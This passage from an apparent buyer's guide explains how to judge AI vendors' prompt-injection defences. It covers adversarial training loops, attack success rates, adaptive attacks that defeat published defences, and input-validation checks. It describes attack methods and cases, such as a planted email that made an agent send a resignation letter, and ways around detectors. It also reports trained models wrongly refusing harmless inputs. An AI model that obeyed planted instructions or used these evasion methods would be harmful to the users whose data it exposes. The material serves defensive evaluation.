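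To test whether the resistance carried over to new situations, the team included the email tool in the training data but left out others, such as the calendar tool. The attack success rate in the table is the share of test conversations in which the best attack text obtained the user's passport number.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
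|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP: a language model keeps rewriting the most promising attacks | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic: one model writes attacks and another suggests improvements | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search: a program adds random fragments of text and keeps those that help | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The training worked very well against random text but much less well against attacks in ordinary language. Against TAP, almost none of the protection carried over from email to the calendar. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 differed from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability partly offset the training, because a model that follows instructions better can also be better at following an attacker's.

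They also report that testing only with older attacks would have misled them. On 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on that model to 18% on Gemini 2.5. They found the much higher rates in the table only when they let the attacks adapt to Gemini 2.5. They acknowledge further limits: training and testing used the same attack methods, each attack aimed at a single extra action, and nearly all the tests used text.

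OpenAI has published two descriptions of its adversarial training loop. One of them, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), concerns a browser agent that reads web pages and clicks and types for the user. OpenAI trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning and let it try out each attack in a simulator. The simulator returned everything the agent had done, along with its reasoning. Outsiders never see that reasoning, so the attacker model had an advantage over real criminals. In one attack it found, a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent on the attacks that currently worked and gave the new version to all Atlas users. The account contains no success rates, so it is evidence that the loop exists but not of how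 much it helps. Like David C, OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that trained alongside a group of defending models. The attacker earned a reward for each successful attack, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. Each simulated environment had its own threat model, which specified what the attacker could control (such as part of a web page or the body of an email) and what counted as success. In a comparison on GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, and earlier versions to train each production model since GPT-5.3.

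OpenAI reports that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. The test environments were new to the model, but it had been trained on attacks from GPT-Red. The figure therefore measures resistance to GPT-Red, and a different attacker might succeed more often. For one type of attack that an early version of GPT-Red discovered, OpenAI says only that the success rate fell from over 95% on GPT-5.1 to below 10%.

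Anthropic published a shorter account when its model Claude Opus 4.5 was new. The company used reinforcement learning on simulated web pages that contained hidden instructions, and rewarded the model for recognising and refusing them. An adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to the defence, succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against Opus 4.5 alone and in 1.4% with Anthropic's improved safeguards added. Anthropic also wrote that human experts consistently found more creative attacks than automated systems did. OpenAI's later comparison favoured automated attacks, but it measured how many scenarios each side could break, not how original the attacks were. A vendor that uses both human experts and automated attacks has a stronger case than one that uses only one of them.

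Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's tests. The result doesn't show how much of that resistance comes from training, which matters because an application vendor's product may use the model without the developer's other safeguards.

### What vendors may call adversarial training

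Some vendors use the term "adversarial training" for ordinary data augmentation, in which engineers add altered copies of the training examples, such as flipped or cropped photos or reworded sentences. This helps a model cope with natural variation, but it involves no attack because nobody is looking for the model's weaknesses. Mądry and colleagues routinely cropped and flipped their colour photos and treated adversarial training as something separate.

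Other vendors train once on a fixed list of known attacks. Chen and colleagues compared a defence of this kind, Meta-SecAlign, with their own loop on the same small model. In a static test, which uses a fixed list of attacks, attacks succeeded on 1.8% of tasks with Meta-SecAlign and 1.4% with the loop. But when an adaptive attacker had up to 800 attempts at each task, it succeeded on 89.1% of tasks with Meta-SecAlign and 12.3% with the loop. Part of the gain came from a change to the loss function, but separate tests showed that the stronger training attacks also helped. Nasr and colleagues (2025) likewise found that training on fixed attacks fails against adaptive ones.

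Training on a fixed list of attacks can also teach a model the wrong pattern. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, gave models two harmless questions in a row. A model trained on attacks that usually came late in the input refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, whereas the original model refused 4% of the second. The training had apparently made the model treat anything near the end of the input as an attack. An email assistant with this fault might pass every attack test yet ignore the last paragraph of ordinary emails.

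The term "adversarial training" fits best when the developer makes new attacks against the current version of the model and trains on those, as in the loop. But training on a fixed list of attacks can also work. Chen and colleagues saved the attacks from their loop and used them to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, without making any new ones. An adaptive attacker then succeeded on 13.3% of tasks, compared with 93.7% for the same model with Meta-SecAlign. If a vendor used a fixed list, the buyer should ask how the list was made and whether the vendor then tested the trained model with adaptive attacks.

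The number of attacks used in training is weak evidence by itself of how well a model is defended. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, compared two attack generators on the same small model. One broke 68.75% of the training tasks at least once and supplied 7,132 attacks, while the other broke 33.39% and supplied 4,282. The model trained on the larger collection was easier to attack afterwards. The strongest of three new attacks succeeded on 47.5% of test tasks, against 27.5% for the other model. The test had only 40 tasks, but the more successful generator produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. He, Wang and colleagues think that generator kept reusing a few strategies in different words. A vendor that reports how many attacks it trained on should also be able to say how many different kinds there were.

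### The records of a real pipeline

All this work leaves files behind, because engineers can't repeat a training run or compare two versions without them. These are the working records to ask for:

| Record | What it contains | What the buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Attack generator history | Each version of the attacker model or program, its date, the model it attacked, and the number and kinds of attacks | Newer versions of the product faced newer attacks |
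| Attack catalogue | Known attacks, where each came from, and who is dealing with it | A recent public case, such as EchoLeak, has an entry |
| Held-out list | Attack methods, tools and conversations that the engineers kept out of training | The list is older than the training run |
| Training configuration | Starting model, data files, shares of attacks and normal tasks, settings, and computing time | The result is the model in the product |
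| Before-and-after results | Success rates of attacks, and scores on normal tasks, for the model with and without the training | Both versions took the same tests, and the attacks on the trained one were new |
| Scoring check | A sample of results that people checked by hand | Somebody knows how often the scoring program is wrong |
| Release history | The same tests for every release | No release is missing |

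Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes how Google produces several of these records. Staff reproduce each new attack, check whether they already have it, classify it by technique and impact, and assign it to an owner. They generate variants of the attack and split these into training and validation sets. They also run simulated attacks on applications such as Gmail and Docs with and without each defence, to see what that defence contributes. The post gives no success rates, but a buyer can use it as an example of what an organised vendor should be able to show.

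The held-out list is easy to overlook, but Google's engineers saw how little of the protection against TAP carried over only because they tested on a held-out calendar tool. A vendor can hold out a tool, a type of attack, or both. Chen and colleagues held out both, training against one attack method and testing against three others, so their results are more convincing than Google's on this point.

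Before-and-after results should cover normal work as well as attacks, because a model that refuses everything is very hard to attack. Effects on normal work vary widely. In one experiment by He and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B completed 40.21% of harmless tasks before training and 15.46% afterwards. Chen and colleagues trained the same model by a different method, and its average score on six ordinary tests barely changed. OpenAI and Google also report no noticeable loss. A vendor's claim that its training did no harm may therefore be true, but the vendor should have figures to support it, including how often the model now refuses legitimate requests.

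The rule for scoring attacks can change a test's results. Chen and colleagues used a test whose official rule counts an attack as successful if a certain word appears in the answer. If the word is "cat", an answer containing "indicate" counts as a success. When the researchers read 1,024 answers themselves, they found 67 such false alarms. They replaced the rule with nine separate judgements by language models, which agreed with their own reading every time. A rule that missed successful attacks would make the vendor's results look better than they are, so a buyer should ask about both kinds of error.

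As with a threat model, the vendor can hand over the less sensitive details, which here are the dates, version numbers, types of attack and results, and show the attacks themselves only in a supervised viewing. The volume of the records should also be plausible. A folder of 50 attacks, all from the same afternoon, can't have come from a loop like the one Chen and colleagues ran.

### Questions for the engineers

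A conversation with someone who worked on the training is often quicker than reading logs. Good questions ask what went wrong:

- Which attacks still worked best after the last round of training? An engineer on Gemini 2.5 could have named attacks in plain language through calendar invitations. "None" is a worrying answer unless the engineer can also say how hard the attacker tried.
- What did your attack generator do when it ran out of ideas? According to He and colleagues, one generator earned its reward for variety by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant text. Most people who have trained such a generator will have a similar story.
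- How do you score a near miss? At Google, many attack texts contained the word "PLACEHOLDER", which the model was supposed to replace with private data. It often sent the word itself, and the team found it hard to decide whether such an attack was worth developing.
- Which harmless inputs did the model start to refuse, and how did you notice? Li and colleagues found that a single word common in attacks could raise wrongful refusals by up to 50%, and that some models did worse on topics missing from their training data.
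- What did you keep out of training, and how did the model do on it?
- Which version did you decide not to release, and why?
- For a fraud detector or an image model: how large a change did you allow, how many steps did the attack take, and what happens just beyond that size?

Someone who has read the same research could improvise answers to most of these questions, so the buyer should check at least one of the vendor's figures against the log, as with the threat-model walk-through. An engineer may also know an answer but need permission to give it, so the buyer should send the questions in advance and ask the vendor to approve what the engineer can say.

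### When a vendor has good reason not to do it

An application vendor usually can't retrain the model, so it relies on the developer's training and published results. It also has to use the model the way the developer trained it to be used. Chen and colleagues' defence depends on the program putting outside content in a separate, labelled part of each request. If the email assistant's program pasted a stranger's email into the same part as the employee's question, the model would have no sign that it should distrust the email. The buyer can ask to see one complete request and check where the outside text goes.

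The application vendor should also limit what a successful attack can do. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends treating an AI agent like a customer service worker whom callers will sometimes deceive. The worker won't spot every lie, so the company also caps the refunds that one person can give. The equivalent for an AI product is a control on every route in the data-flow drawing that leads from outside content to a harmful action. When ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, a check either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. These controls don't require access to the model's parameters, and neither do several of the defences that Gavish lists, including user confirmation, cleaning web addresses, and rules about which tools may follow one another.

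Such measures can achieve more than the training does. In the calendar tests by Shi and colleagues, the TAP attack succeeded in 94.6% of conversations with the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5. With the older Gemini 2.0, which had no such training, ending the input with a warning not to reveal private information cut the rate to 10.8%. The rate was lowest, at 6.2%, for Gemini 2.5 with the warning. The researchers caution that the warning may suit their simple test unusually well, and it would hinder users who want the assistant to share their details. Still, an application vendor can add and test such a warning in a day, and the buyer can ask for the results with and without it.

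A vendor that fine-tunes a model has less excuse for skipping adversarial training, because it can change the parameters. Cost is also a weaker objection than it was, because Chen and colleagues released their saved attacks for anyone to use, and training the larger model on them took seven hours on eight processors. The vendor might still reasonably decide against adversarial training for a product that can do little harm, such as a summariser that has no tools and sees no private data. It should then record that decision and its reasons in the threat model.

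Adversarial training is also unnecessary when no attacker can influence the model's inputs. An example is a model that predicts when a factory's pumps will need repair, using only data from the factory's own sensors on a closed network. Anyone who could alter the readings could probably damage the pumps directly. The vendor should be able to show on its data-flow diagram that nothing from outside reaches the model. It should still check for impossible readings, because sensors also fail on their own. Data poisoning needs a separate check, because an attacker might have reached the training data even if the live system is closed. If the next version uses maintenance notes written by outside contractors, the reason for skipping adversarial training no longer holds.

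## Reading a vendor's attack-test results

A vendor that has tested its AI product against attackers usually reports the result as a single percentage, the attack success rate. This is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The rate depends on the product, but also on who attacked it, how many tries they had and what the testers counted as a success. In Anthropic's tests of screen control, where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, the rate for the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, rose from 0% to 78.6% when the company used a stronger attacker.

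### How testers produce the number

Tests of an email assistant use the same kind of simulated mailboxes and scoring as the training loop, but a person, rather than a program, may write the attacks. Each scenario combines a mailbox, an employee's request and a goal for the attacker. The testers run as many attempts as they can, then divide the number of successes by a total.

An attack success rate can be several times higher when it is counted by scenario instead of by attempt. Suppose testers make ten attempts in each of 50 scenarios, and 20 of the 500 attempts succeed, spread across eight scenarios. The success rate is then 4% of attempts or 16% of scenarios. The 4% is closer to the chance that one malicious email works, and the 16% is closer to the share of goals that a patient attacker can reach. A buyer needs both figures, and a vendor that gives only one will probably choose the lower.

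Testers also decide which attempts to leave out. In its browser tests, Anthropic counts only the hidden instructions that reached the model, because an attack the model never encountered doesn't test its resistance. A vendor that counts unseen attacks as failed attacks can lower its reported attack success rate by placing them in places the product seldom reads.

Changes in scoring can look like changes in the product. Anthropic and Gray Swan, a security firm that tests its models, found and corrected scoring faults in one benchmark, and Anthropic warns that the new figures may differ from those in its older system cards. A vendor that reports a falling attack success rate over several releases should be able to confirm that it scored them all the same way.

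### Static tests and adaptive attacks

A static test uses a fixed list of attacks. It takes little effort to run and is repeatable, so it suits checking that a new release is no worse than the last one. However, the defence's designers may have known the same attacks when they built it, an advantage they lose against an adaptive attack.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had near-zero attack success rates in the papers that introduced them. The team chose the attack most likely to work against each defence and adapted it to that defence. Success rates rose above 90% for most of the 12.

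| Class of defence | How it should work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Extra text reminds the model of the user's task, marks which text to trust or discourages harmful answers | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%. RPO: 96% to 98% |
| Training on existing attacks | The model learns to resist a prepared collection of attacks | Meta SecAlign: 96%. Circuit Breakers: 100%. StruQ: every case tested |
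| Detectors | A separate program labels inputs or outputs as attacks and blocks them | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%. PIGuard: 71% |
| Secret checks | The system runs a hidden test that an injection should disturb | Data Sentinel: bypassed in every case. MELON: 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

Static tests, which used a standard set of known attacks, produced far lower success rates, as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against Meta SecAlign. A buyer who saw only these figures would have thought all three defences nearly perfect. The results can't be used to rank the defences, because the team tested each one in roughly the way its designers had.

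Knowing how a defence works helps the attacker, as the two MELON figures illustrate, but keeping the design secret gave only modest protection, since the attack still worked 76% of the time without that knowledge. In the detector tests, the attacker also saw the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger emailing a company would not normally see this score, but someone who has bought the same detector might.

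The attackers also had plenty of computing power, because Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could hold at all, not how much effort it would take to break. That effort matters to a buyer. A small company that mostly faces opportunists may benefit from a detector that a determined expert can beat, and Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors block some unsophisticated attacks. A bank or a government ministry should expect attackers more like those in the study. None of the 12 defences limited what the product could do after an attack succeeded, so the results don't count against controls such as the email assistant's approval step.

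People did better than automated attacks. More than 500 people took part in an online contest that the team organised. On a selected set of scenarios, one automated attack succeeded in 69%, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. This compares hundreds of people with a single program, so it doesn't prove that one expert beats one program. The team also checked every successful attack by hand, because the models often used for scoring can be fooled.

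### What a public contest can measure

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a larger contest that Gray Swan ran with government institutes and several model developers. Competing for $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate an AI agent by planting instructions in material it would read. They attacked 13 models that were using software tools, writing code or controlling a screen. They succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

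The share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded is less reassuring than those rates. Participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The 0.5% also averages over beginners, experts and half-finished experiments. A few skilled participants accounted for much of the success, so an expert's attempts would succeed more often than the average.

The scoring rule also lowered the figures. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user an answer with no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in roughly 16% of attempts, but hid it from the user in only about half of those. A buyer who worries about concealed attacks might prefer this stricter rule, but one whose assistant can send the price list to a competitor will care about every time it does so, whether or not the sales manager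 can tell afterwards.

In other respects, the conditions favoured the attackers. They could read the whole conversation before writing anything, and they knew the exact action they had to cause. They could watch the agent's response and try again, and the agent was certain to read their text. A real attacker would have to discover the names of the company's tools or the identifier of a particular email. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They didn't test attacks over several turns, which might succeed more often.

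Successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with little sign that the attackers ran out of ideas. Even a 0.5% success rate matters, because a busy agent may read thousands of outside documents a day.

#### Training mattered more than capability

Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's capability, measured by its score on a test of difficult science questions called GPQA Diamond, and how often attacks on it succeeded. The correlation was −0.31, which could easily have arisen by chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, yet attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The company that made a model predicted its resistance better than its score did, and the researchers attribute this to how each company trains its models.

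They didn't vary the training themselves, so this is an inference from a pattern. Within Anthropic's range, the more capable models resisted better, with rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Capability may therefore help when the training is similar. Still, pointing to a model's general intelligence doesn't answer a question about prompt injection.

#### Old attacks make easy tests

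After the contest, the organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an easy target, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The other models were each vulnerable to between 44% and 81% of the attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5. So the difficulty of a static test depends heavily on where its attacks came from. If they were collected from weak models, a strong model will show an attack success rate near zero, even if it would do badly against new attacks.

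Many attacks that had beaten a model also failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model. A test that runs each attack once will therefore give a slightly different success rate each time, and a vendor shouldn't present a drop from, say, 3% to 2% as strong evidence of improvement.

### Whether the tested setup is the product on sale

An accurate test result may not describe the product a buyer receives, most often because the developer tested the model with safeguards that the vendor's product lacks. Anthropic turns its safeguards on by default in many of its own agent products, so an application vendor that uses the API needs to know whether the results with or without safeguards apply to its product.

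A model's standing instructions also affect its test results. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's own website, where it receives safety instructions, than through the API without them. Those tests covered misuse by users, not prompt injection, but they are a reason not to quote results from a developer's chatbot for another product that only uses the same model.

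Test results also may not carry over between products that share a model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 have the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A jailbreak test of Fable in those fields would overstate the protection in a product built on Mythos.

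Testers may receive a different version of a model from the one customers get. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), notes that the evaluation group METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2, which was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. METR was measuring ability, not resistance to attack, but the results of a security test on an early version might also not apply to the released one. The buyer should ask for the full version name of the tested model and compare it with the one in the product's settings.

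A single setting can change attack-test results. Extended thinking, for example, lets a model reason at length before it acts. On a benchmark of 19 tool-use scenarios with 100 attempts each, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 21.7% of cases with extended thinking and 14.8% without it. In screen control, extended thinking made the model slightly safer. Anthropic could not explain the benchmark result because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios secret from developers. That secrecy also makes the result more trustworthy, since Anthropic could not have trained the model on the scenarios.

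### A system card worked through

Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 is good for practice because it separates results by type of work, number of attempts and safeguards. The table covers three of its tests. The figures for repeated attempts are the share of goals or scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

| Type of work | One attempt, no safeguards | Repeated attempts, no safeguards | One attempt, with safeguards | Repeated attempts, with safeguards |
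|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (200 attempts, extended thinking) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Screen control (200 attempts, extended thinking) | 17.8% | 78.6% | 9.7% | 57.1% |
| Browser (10 attempts, standard thinking) | 0.49% | 2.83% | 0.08% | 0.77% |

The rows differ widely. The same model resisted every attack in one kind of work, but attacks succeeded in most scenarios in another. A vendor whose product controls a screen would mislead its customers by quoting the coding row, even though the figure is genuine.

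In the coding test, the attacker had 200 attempts at each goal and never succeeded. The news site VentureBeat described this as a 0% success rate across 200 attempts, which makes the test sound considerably smaller than it was. The same attacker reached 87.5% of the goals against the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 when that model ran without safeguards or extended thinking, so weak attacks cannot explain the 0%.

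The card doesn't give the number of scenarios for screen control, but all the rates after 200 attempts are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that there were 14. If so, the attacker won in 11 scenarios without safeguards and in eight with them. The safeguards helped, but one scenario more or less would move either rate by about seven percentage points. The vendor should be able to supply the count or ask the developer for it.

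The screen-control test replaced an easier one. On the older test, Opus 4.6 had an attack success rate of 0% with extended thinking and 7.14% without it, after 200 attempts and with no safeguards. Gray Swan's stronger attacker raised those rates to 78.6% and 85.7%. Anthropic points out that this attacker was tuned to beat Claude, that the scenarios were simple and that the model could always find the planted text, so attacks on real products would probably succeed less often. A company deserves some credit for replacing a test once its models score 0%, since it could have kept publishing that result.

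In the card's browser test of 389 scenarios, attackers succeeded in 0.26% with the older safeguards and 0.77% with the new ones. That is one scenario against three, a difference that may be chance. But the new safeguards raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real use. A vendor may reasonably accept slightly weaker protection for a product that people can work with, and the buyer can ask to see both the attack success rate and the false alarm rate.

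### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who can send one email can usually send a hundred. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The formula works by way of the failures. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times, and in every other case at least one succeeds. Small rates grow quickly:

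| Success rate of one attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Almost 100% |
| 17.8% | 85.9% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

By this formula, the 17.8% rate for screen control would rise to about 86% after ten attempts and nearly 100% well before the 200th. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, even though the attacker was also learning from its failures, which should have raised the rate.

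The formula overshoots because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose an attack works 35.6% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half. The average success rate for one attempt is 17.8%. After ten attempts, the attack has succeeded in about 49% of scenarios, and more attempts can't raise that above 50%. Later attempts add little because most are made in scenarios where the attack has already succeeded or never will.

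Anthropic's browser results for the older Claude Opus 4.5 follow the same pattern. With extended thinking and no safeguards, 6.40% of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, the attacker would have succeeded within ten tries in about 48% of scenarios, but the measured figure was 18.77%. A buyer who knows only the single-attempt rate can use the formula for a pessimistic estimate. A better option is to ask for the measured rates after one, ten and 100 attempts, and for a list of the scenarios where the attacker won, which shows the product's weak spots.

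The number of attempts to allow for depends on the product. An attacker can try again on an email assistant every day with almost no effort, and may go unnoticed. If the system raises an alarm after three suspicious messages, the number is lower. The vendor should therefore be able to say how many failed attempts it would take for one of its staff to find out.

### What a result of 0% allows

If a test produces no successes, the true rate may still be above zero. Suppose the true rate is *p* and the testers run *n* independent trials. The chance that they see no success at all is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't reasonably exclude:

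$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

When no attack succeeds in n trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The upper limit is about 10% after 30 trials and about 1% after 300. Claude Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, so attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar ones.

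The right value of *n* depends on the question. In the coding test of Opus 4.6, the models' rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit 40 goals. At 200 attempts per goal, that makes 8,000 attempts. But attempts at the same goal are closely related, so they are weak evidence of how the model would handle a goal that nobody tried. For new goals, the cautious choice is *n* = 40, which allows a rate of up to 7.5%.

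The rule also covers only attacks like those in the test. It would have been just as valid for the screen-control test in which Opus 4.5 scored 0%, but it could not have predicted what the stronger attacker would do. No formula can correct for attacks that the testers didn't think of. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, writing that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The caution was about tests of whether the model behaves as intended, but it also applies to attack tests.

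### Current figures and how to compare them

Attack-test results go out of date quickly. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 in June and the card for Fable 5.1 in September, then released Fable 5.2 in November. A vendor whose product now runs on Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 should supply the developer's results for that exact model.

Published figures for models from the summer of 2026 give an idea of what to expect:

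| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, with an adaptive attacker and 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test of prompt injection, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct prompt injections from OpenAI's own attacker, GPT-Red | 0.05% |

The coding figure comes from Digital Applied (2026), which also gives 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The Decoder reports the Gray Swan result, in which Opus 4.8 had a rate of 5.5%. These figures suggest that the best models now resist most known kinds of prompt injection, but that persistent attackers still get through occasionally.

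These percentages don't establish which developer is ahead, because each has its own attacker, scenarios and number of attempts, and OpenAI's 0.05% covers a different type of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 failed more often when the attack arrived through tools and outside content. An email assistant mainly faces attacks like these, so its vendor should not rely on the figure for direct injection.

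Test results may not be comparable even when they come from the same company. Opus 4.6 had a rate of 0% in Anthropic's coding test in February, and the later Opus 4.8 had 2.09% in the coding test reported in June. The newer model may have been weaker, or the attacks may have been better. Only a test of both models with the same attacks could show whether the newer model was weaker. The fairest comparisons between developers come from outsiders who test every model in the same way, as Gray Swan did in its contest.

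Anthropic's cards are the easiest to compare with one another because they report results separately for each type of work, number of attempts and set of safeguards. The buyer can ask for the same breakdown for any other developer's model, including Google's Gemini 4. Developers also correct their cards, sometimes soon after publication. Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview the day after publishing it. A vendor that quotes a card should give the date of the version it used.

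### Questions to put to any reported figure

- Is this a share of attempts or of scenarios, and how many of each were there?
- Did the attacker adapt to this product, or did the testers run a saved list? If it was a list, which models had those attacks beaten before?
- What could the attacker see and know, and how does the rate change after one, ten and 100 attempts?
- What counted as a success, and did a person check a sample of the scoring?
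- Which safeguards were on, and does the buyer's version have the same ones?
- Which model version, settings and tools did the testers use, and what has changed since?
- If the figure is 0%, what is three divided by the number of scenarios, and how well did the same attacks work on a weaker model?
- When did someone last try a stronger attacker, and what happened?

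## Checking input validation and attack detectors

An application vendor usually has to build or buy the safeguards that run outside the model. Many of these safeguards validate input, and the simplest way to assess them is to follow one input through the product.

### One email's path through the checks

Suppose a stranger emails the sales manager an enquiry with a PDF brochure that contains hidden instructions for the email assistant. In a well-built product, the vendor's program runs six checks. Most appear in OWASP's *Input threats*, a catalogue of attacks through a model's inputs and the defences against them.

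1. Type, size and format. The program accepts only the kinds of file that the product needs, and rejects a file that is too large or isn't what its name suggests. Size matters because a very long input can weaken the effect of the vendor's standing instructions.

2. Decoding to one standard form. Computers can store the same visible word in many ways, so the program converts the text to a single form before it looks for anything suspicious. The standard conversion leaves some gaps. It doesn't merge a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, for example, so the program needs a separate step for look-alikes.

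3. Removal of hidden text. The program strips out invisible characters and text that a human reader wouldn't see, such as white letters on a white page. It can't simply delete every invisible character, because some languages, including Persian, use them in normal spelling.

4. Labelling by source. The program puts the email and the brochure in a marked part of the request and tells the model to treat that part only as information. The model may still obey an instruction there, so labelling only lowers the risk.

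5. The detector. It reads the cleaned text and blocks anything that looks like an attack.

6. Output checks. The model returns an answer or a command, and the program examines it before showing it or acting on it. It might remove unknown web addresses, look for private data, or stop a request for a summary that has somehow led to a thousand outgoing emails. OWASP considers watching what the product actually does to be often the most reliable kind of detection.

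The detector has to run after the decoding step, or an attacker can use unusual characters to evade it. The model also has to receive the same cleaned text that the detector checked, because otherwise the check doesn't apply to the model's input.

A missing label can also disable a later check. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, which documents the filters on its Azure OpenAI service, the detector for indirect attacks requires the application to embed and format documents in a certain way. A vendor could therefore switch the detector on and truthfully tell a buyer that it uses it, but leave incoming emails unchecked because it forgot to mark them as documents.

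### Images, recordings and stored documents

A model that reads images can follow instructions in them. OWASP gives the example of a helpdesk assistant that receives a screenshot with small, faint text telling it to reveal a secret key. The vendor can extract the text from each image and run it through the same checks it uses for emails. This won't catch every attack, because an attacker can adjust an image's pixels to steer the model without using any words.

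Audio needs a separate check because Microsoft's filters don't cover audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. If the email assistant transcribes voicemail, its program should treat the transcript as untrusted text and send it through all the later checks. Vendors can easily miss this because the transcript comes from their own software and looks like internal data.

Many products keep a searchable collection of files and pass the relevant ones to the model when somebody asks a question. An attacker's file may sit in the collection for months before a search retrieves it. If a vendor checks files only on arrival, later detector updates won't protect against files already stored, so it should check them again on retrieval or rescan the collection after each update.

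Responses from other software need checking too. When the assistant looks up a customer's address in a sales database, the program can confirm that the response has the right fields and that the address is valid. But a valid address can still belong to an attacker, and the program can detect that only by comparing the address with a trusted record.

### Numbers and sensor readings

Models that read numbers allow stricter checks. For the model that predicts pump repairs, a range check rejects a temperature that the sensor can't measure. A plausibility check compares readings with each other and with earlier ones, so it can reject readings that show full flow from a pump that is switched off, or a heavy steel casing cooling by 40 degrees in a second. In a table of customer data, a customer age of 20 and an account age of 25 years are each ordinary, but they can't belong in the same record.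 OWASP suggests finding unusual combinations with statistical measures such as the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the columns normally vary together.

These checks catch faults and clumsy attacks but are weak against a careful adversarial example, which the attacker has designed to look normal. The disguised payment in the fraud example had the same values for its two features as a legitimate payment from a long-standing customer, so no range or plausibility check on those features could have stopped it.

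The vendor has a better chance of noticing an attacker's search for a working adversarial example than of noticing the example itself. OWASP estimates that an attacker who knows nothing about a model's internals needs thousands of queries to find one, and these queries tend to resemble one another. A vendor can look for runs of similar queries and limit how fast anyone can send them. At one query a minute, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about a week. A rate limit doesn't help if the attacker developed the attack on a copy of the model, or if the attack works the first time, as a prompt injection may.

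### Why ordinary language is harder to validate than a database query

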